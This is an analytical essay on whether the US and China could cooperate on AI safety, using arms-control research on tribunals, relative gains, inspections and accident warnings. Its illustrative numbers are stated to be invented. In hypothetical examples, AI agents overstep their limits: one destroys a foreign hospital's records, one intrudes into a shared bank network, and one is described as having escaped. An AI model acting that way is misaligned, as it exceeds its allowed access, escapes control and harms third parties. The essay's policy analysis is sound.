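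Guzman explains why states refuse outside judges by looking at what a state loses when a tribunal rules against it. He doubts that sovereignty alone explains much, because states are just as sovereign when they accept judges. In an ordinary lawsuit the loser pays the winner, but a state that loses before an international tribunal mostly loses reputation, which the winner doesn't gain. Accepting a judge therefore makes both states more likely to keep their promises, but leaves them jointly worse off whenever one breaks a promise anyway. When the stakes are high, a government may well break its promise and accept the damage to its reputation, so Guzman expects fewer dispute settlement clauses in high-stakes treaties. He also expects fewer in treaties between two states, and where tribunals are likely to make mistakes.

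A US-China treaty on advanced AI would have all three disadvantages. A narrower agreement on compensation for accidents might avoid most of them. If an American AI agent destroyed a Chinese hospital's records, an arbitrator could decide what the repairs should cost without ruling on either country's security policy, and the payment would benefit the victim.

### When the rival gains more

Two rivals can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both, because each also cares about who gains more. Scholars call this a concern for relative gains. Suppose joint research on controlling AI agents would be worth 10 points to the United States and 15 to China. Both would be better off, but an American official who expects a conflict with China may see only that China would gain five points more than the United States.

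Governments also use talks to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims in arms negotiations. Policymakers have usually pursued several at once, and Maurer finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably suspect that an American safety proposal would also slow China down. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem in the two countries' AI competition.

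Relative gains matter most when a rival can use its gain to threaten others. That is a reason to be cautious about sharing safety research, but hardly a reason to hesitate before warning China that an AI agent is out of control in a payment network. A government that would welcome the damage won't send the warning, but damage to a large trading partner's banks would probably spread to its own banks.

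### Inspections that reveal too much

States in an arms race could save money by agreeing to limits, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a government could remove this fear by admitting inspectors, but often refuses because the inspectors would see too much.

They model this as a game in which one state could secretly build a weapon and the other wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. Any monitoring has to meet two requirements:

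- **Transparency.** The chance of catching a cheat must be high enough that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security.** The monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

The first requirement sets a minimum chance of catching a cheat, and the second sets a maximum. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose, for example, that a 60 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If inspections become dangerous only above 80 percent, the two states can agree on any level from 60 to 80 percent, but if they become dangerous above 40 percent, no inspection scheme can meet both requirements. The states can do without inspectors if satellites and spies already give them a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating.

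Iraq is the most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed the programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In recordings captured later, he and his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

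Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen. Britain and other powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any Soviet missile site, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two countries agreed on narrower inspections in 1987. By then the Americans had devised a factory-gate sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

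Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. But they judge the danger of inspections largely by what leaders believed, and beliefs can change for political reasons. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections in the 1980s mainly because they decided that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence rather than military strength.

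AI is harder to monitor than battleships but easier to monitor than missile factories. The largest data centres are easy to see from outside, so rivals could probably agree to limit their number without sending anyone in. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar power, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. A dangerous AI model may also look like a commercial product, and a search for it could expose other secrets in the same building. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want to give up valuable civilian uses of a technology to control its military ones. Methods that check a computing job without copying the model would help, much as the factory sensor did.

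A state can reveal too much even in ordinary talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that the United States should keep talking to China about AI because the talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". She said this included understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials who read her remarks would have had good reason to say less at the next meeting.

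### When a warning is worth sending

A government that discovers a danger from its own country's AI has to decide whether to tell a rival. A simple model treats this as a comparison of benefit and cost. The government warns if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the probability of harm if it stays silent, p₁ is the probability if it warns, L is its own loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of disclosure.

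The numbers from here on are invented. Suppose an American agent has entered a network that both American and Chinese banks use. Without a warning to Beijing, there is a 10 percent chance of a failure that would do the United States 500 units of harm. A warning would reduce the chance to 4 percent, which lowers the expected harm by 30 units (6 percent of 500). Washington would send the warning if disclosure did 20 units of harm to the United States, but not if it did 40.

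The formula leaves out China's loss. If China would lose 2,000 from the failure, the warning would be worth 150 to the two countries together, but Washington would lose 40 by giving it and would still keep quiet. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on terms in advance. Suppose that 25 of the 40 comes from revealing secrets and 15 from blame.

| Terms | What the warning is worth | Cost | Decision |
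|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed terms | 30 | 40 | Stay silent |
| Narrow message fields | 25 | 20 | Warn |
| No-fault terms | 30 | 28 | Warn |
| Reciprocity | 42 | 40 | Warn |
| Go-between with a 20 percent risk of leaks | 20 | 8 | Warn |
| Go-between with a 60 percent risk of leaks | 20 | 24 | Stay silent |

Narrow message fields limit the warning to facts such as times and network addresses. In the table, this reduces the harm from lost secrets from 25 to 5, but the recipient also learns less, so the chance of failure falls only to 5 percent.

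No-fault terms bar both governments from treating a warning as an admission of liability, which reduces the harm from blame from 15 to 3. Fear of blame is also a weaker reason to stay silent if the victim will probably discover the truth anyway, since a government that hid an accident usually looks worse than one that reported it.

Under reciprocity, each side keeps warning only as long as the other does. A side that stays silent therefore risks losing future warnings, which are worth 12 in the table.

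A neutral go-between could remove the sender's name and most of the technical details, so the sender bears the full loss of 40 only if the go-between leaks. But passing messages through a third party takes time, and in this example the chance of failure falls only to 6 percent. Coe and Vaynman also favour neutral monitors in principle but point out that both sides must trust them. The United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspection body in Iraq. A go-between would offer little anonymity in AI anyway, because so few countries have companies that build the strongest models.

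These terms work better together. A narrow message under no-fault terms would cost 8 and be worth 25.

### False alarms and false reports

The recipient also has to decide whether to act on a warning. Suppose China would lose 8 by shutting down the bank network for a day, but would avoid an expected loss of 40 if the warning is real. Shutting it down makes sense only if the warning has more than a one-in-five chance of being real. If nine of the last ten warnings were false, Beijing will reasonably ignore the next one, so sending it will no longer make anyone safer.

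A first response that takes less effort helps. If checking the network's records takes little effort and would catch a real intruder in time, the check is worthwhile even when only one warning in ten is real.

False alarms also weaken inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms grow more common, because a state that keeps its promises may be punished anyway.

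A government can also lie. It might pass off spying as an accident, or report an invented intrusion and study the reply to learn which intrusions its rival can detect. Lying is riskier when a warning includes details the recipient can check, as in the Krasnoyarsk case. But because one exposed lie could make a channel useless, a clever government would probably save its lie for the start of a war, when even a long record of honest warnings is weak protection against deception.

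### Companies have the facts but no standing

Governments can only pass on what they know, and the companies that build AI systems usually know first. Most forums give these companies no standing, meaning they cannot bring a complaint or take part in their own name. In Koremenos's 2009 sample, 28 percent of the security treaties gave a formal role to a body other than a state, and that body was always an existing intergovernmental organisation, never a private firm.

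*Disputes in International Investment and Trade* (Ossa, Staiger and Sykes, 2020) explains that investment treaties, unlike typical trade agreements, let investors sue a state themselves, usually for monetary compensation. An AI company could perhaps use such a treaty if a foreign government seized its data centre, but it would be little use for reporting that the company's own AI agent had escaped.

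A company weighs the costs and benefits of a warning before its government can. Suppose the bank failure would cost the American developer 100. The warning is worth only 6 to the company, while lawsuits and lost customers might cost it 15. The company would therefore stay silent, and the US government would never learn that there is a decision to make. A legal duty to report would change this if the expected fine for silence were more than 9. With an even chance of getting caught, the fine itself would have to exceed 18.

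Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that US and Chinese companies would keep pressing for an advantage even if their countries had a shared alert system. Denmark and Sweden faced a milder form of this problem when they agreed in 1974 to clean up the strait between them. Koremenos's researchers noted that private industry might not follow the rules even if the two governments tightened them.

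An AI company with full standing could file complaints to hurt a foreign competitor, and its account of its own accident would be self-serving. Governments could instead bring company engineers to technical meetings and take responsibility for what the engineers say.

### Why rivals can still cooperate

Rivals can cooperate without trusting each other, which is the best reason for optimism. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two hostile states can keep a deal as long as each would notice cheating in time, and some deal would always be possible if inspections exposed no other secrets. The interwar naval treaties restrained spending on large warships for over a decade among countries that later fought each other. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

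Political conditions can also change quickly. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an arms agreement between adversaries possible. A proposal that Beijing or Washington rejects this year may therefore be worth keeping for later.

Exchanging warnings about accidents requires less of states than any of these treaties did, since neither side gives up a weapon or admits an inspector. But Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare, and most of the Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. So those treaties are better evidence that states could agree to limit huge data centres than that they would exchange sensitive facts about models.

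### How talks can do harm

Some critics think talks with hostile governments leave a country less safe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government comes to value negotiation for its own sake, and then avoids confronting violations and keeps honouring an agreement after the other side has stopped. The institute draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book was subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*.

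An American official who suspected China of a serious AI-related intrusion might also keep quiet to save the next round of talks, though most of the evidence so far is against this. The United States proposed the alert system to Beijing twelve days after it publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models. It also pressed its complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years.

Delay is a more serious worry, because AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. A government that is ahead in AI has little reason to hurry, and one that is behind may use the talks to catch up. Both can tell their legislatures to wait for the result. The harm depends on what the legislatures would otherwise have done, and is greatest when a government shelves a useful law that was ready.

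Overestimating the benefits of consultation can make a country less safe, even if everyone negotiates in good faith. Suppose officials believe that a new channel has cut the chance of a bank failure from 10 percent to 4 percent, but the true figure is 9 percent. They therefore drop a reporting law that would have cut the chance to 6 percent. If the failure would cause a loss of 500, the expected loss is then 45 instead of 30, even though the channel slightly reduced the risk.

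A broad review of research supports the critics' pessimism about treaties. Its leader describes the ten-year effort to gather evidence on their effects in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. However, a treaty that achieves nothing isn't necessarily harmful. To show harm, critics would need cases of governments relaxing their own precautions because they had signed a treaty. The interwar naval treaties are a partial example, since the powers spent less on large warships but continued other kinds of arming. An AI agreement that covered only the biggest training runs could have a similar effect if companies shifted spending to smaller, unmonitored runs.
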